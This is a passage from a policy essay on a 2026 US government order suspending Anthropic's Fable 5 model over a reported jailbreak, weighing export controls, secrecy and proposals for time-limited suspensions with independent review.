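OpenAI was also negotiating with the government in June. On 26 June, it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners". *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes the announcement. OpenAI had told the government which partners were taking part. It called the limited release a short-term step towards broader availability in the following weeks, and said, either to Axios or publicly, that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

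A government request was hard to refuse two weeks after the order against Anthropic. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework that let developers give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release and choose trusted partners together with officials. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow this path. A person familiar with the matter had already described the June order to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

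GPT-5.6, like Mythos Preview, went first to selected users. But even if government testing revealed a dangerous ability, the thirty-day testing period would leave maintainers little time to fix the flaws the model can find.

In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without published criteria, a developer can't tell in advance whether its model will pass, so it may hold back a safe one. The public can't tell how demanding the test was for a model that passed. Outsiders also can't work out how often the reviewers are right, because that requires knowing what they decided and why.

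### What speed bought and what a wider review might have caught

The government's order led to a worldwide shutdown little more than a day after Jassy's warning. If attackers were already using a serious jailbreak, each day saved was valuable. Anthropic could also switch Fable 5 back on if the order turned out to be a mistake.

But restoring the model did not undo all the harm the shutdown had caused. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, and politicians in several countries concluded that their countries should depend less on American AI. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models.

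A wider review could have caught several problems within days. Testers could have tried Amazon's prompts on other models. Anthropic's engineers could have explained that a ban on foreign users would shut out Americans too. Lawyers could have pointed out, as Mayer Brown does, that the export control bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

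Adding more government departments would not necessarily have provided this. The Defense Department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The National Security Agency, part of that department, had wanted export controls before anyone reported the jailbreak. Reviewers from either might have interpreted the evidence as Lutnick did. An outside team repeating Amazon's tests could have contributed more than three departments only reading the report.

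### Correcting a decision whose grounds are secret

Some secrecy was reasonable, since publishing a jailbreak gives attackers instructions. But the government could have explained its decision without describing the technique. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests public guidance on the kind of threat, what a company must do to end it, and whether other models might have the same weakness. With that information, outside researchers could have tested whether Fable 5 was unusual.

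A common scale for jailbreaks would also help. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's tests, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. But Anthropic proposed the scale after a dispute it had a stake in, so someone else should set the score at which the government may act.

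Congress and the courts can examine evidence that the public can't see. Congress questioned Kessler only after the order had ended, and Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its powers. A judge could decide that question without knowing how the jailbreak worked, but lawsuits rarely finish within 18 days.

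The government could also borrow a method from Anthropic, which published cryptographic hashes of the details of unpatched flaws when it announced Project Glasswing. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but it changes if anyone alters them. Officials could publish a hash of their risk assessment on the day of an order, and the assessment itself once the danger had passed. Anyone could then check that officials had not invented their reasons afterwards, and judge whether those reasons were good.

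### A temporary order with a mandatory review

The June order turned out to be temporary, but Lutnick had set no end date, and whether it continued was up to him. Alternatively, one official could suspend a model immediately, with the suspension ending after, say, ten days unless a separate body confirmed it. In the earlier model of delay, a quick suspension followed by a panel's review had a lower expected loss than either the official or the panel acting alone.

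In the example with the three-day test, such a review would keep the 3 units gained at the start and avoid most of the 12 lost later. If the test instead showed the jailbreak was serious, the reviewers would extend the suspension. They could also decide on each model separately, which might have returned Mythos 5 to defenders much sooner.

The reviewers should include people who did not ask for the order and can run their own tests. They would need access to the secret evidence, unlike most members of the EU's AI panel. They could then say publicly, as METR did in its review of Anthropic, whether their conclusion depended on evidence they could not publish.

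A deadline can also cause a wrongful release if a dangerous model returns because the reviewers are slow or can't agree. The reviewers could therefore be allowed to extend the suspension once, for a fixed period and with written reasons. But if officials could renew it without limit, the review would become a formality.

An end date would also change the negotiations. Anthropic lost sales every day its models were offline and was preparing to go public, so it had strong reasons to accept whatever would end the order. Its promises of earlier testing and more computing power for the government may well be good policy, but they do not show that the jailbreak was dangerous. If the suspension expired by default, officials would have to persuade the reviewers that the model is unsafe and could not just wait for the company to give in.
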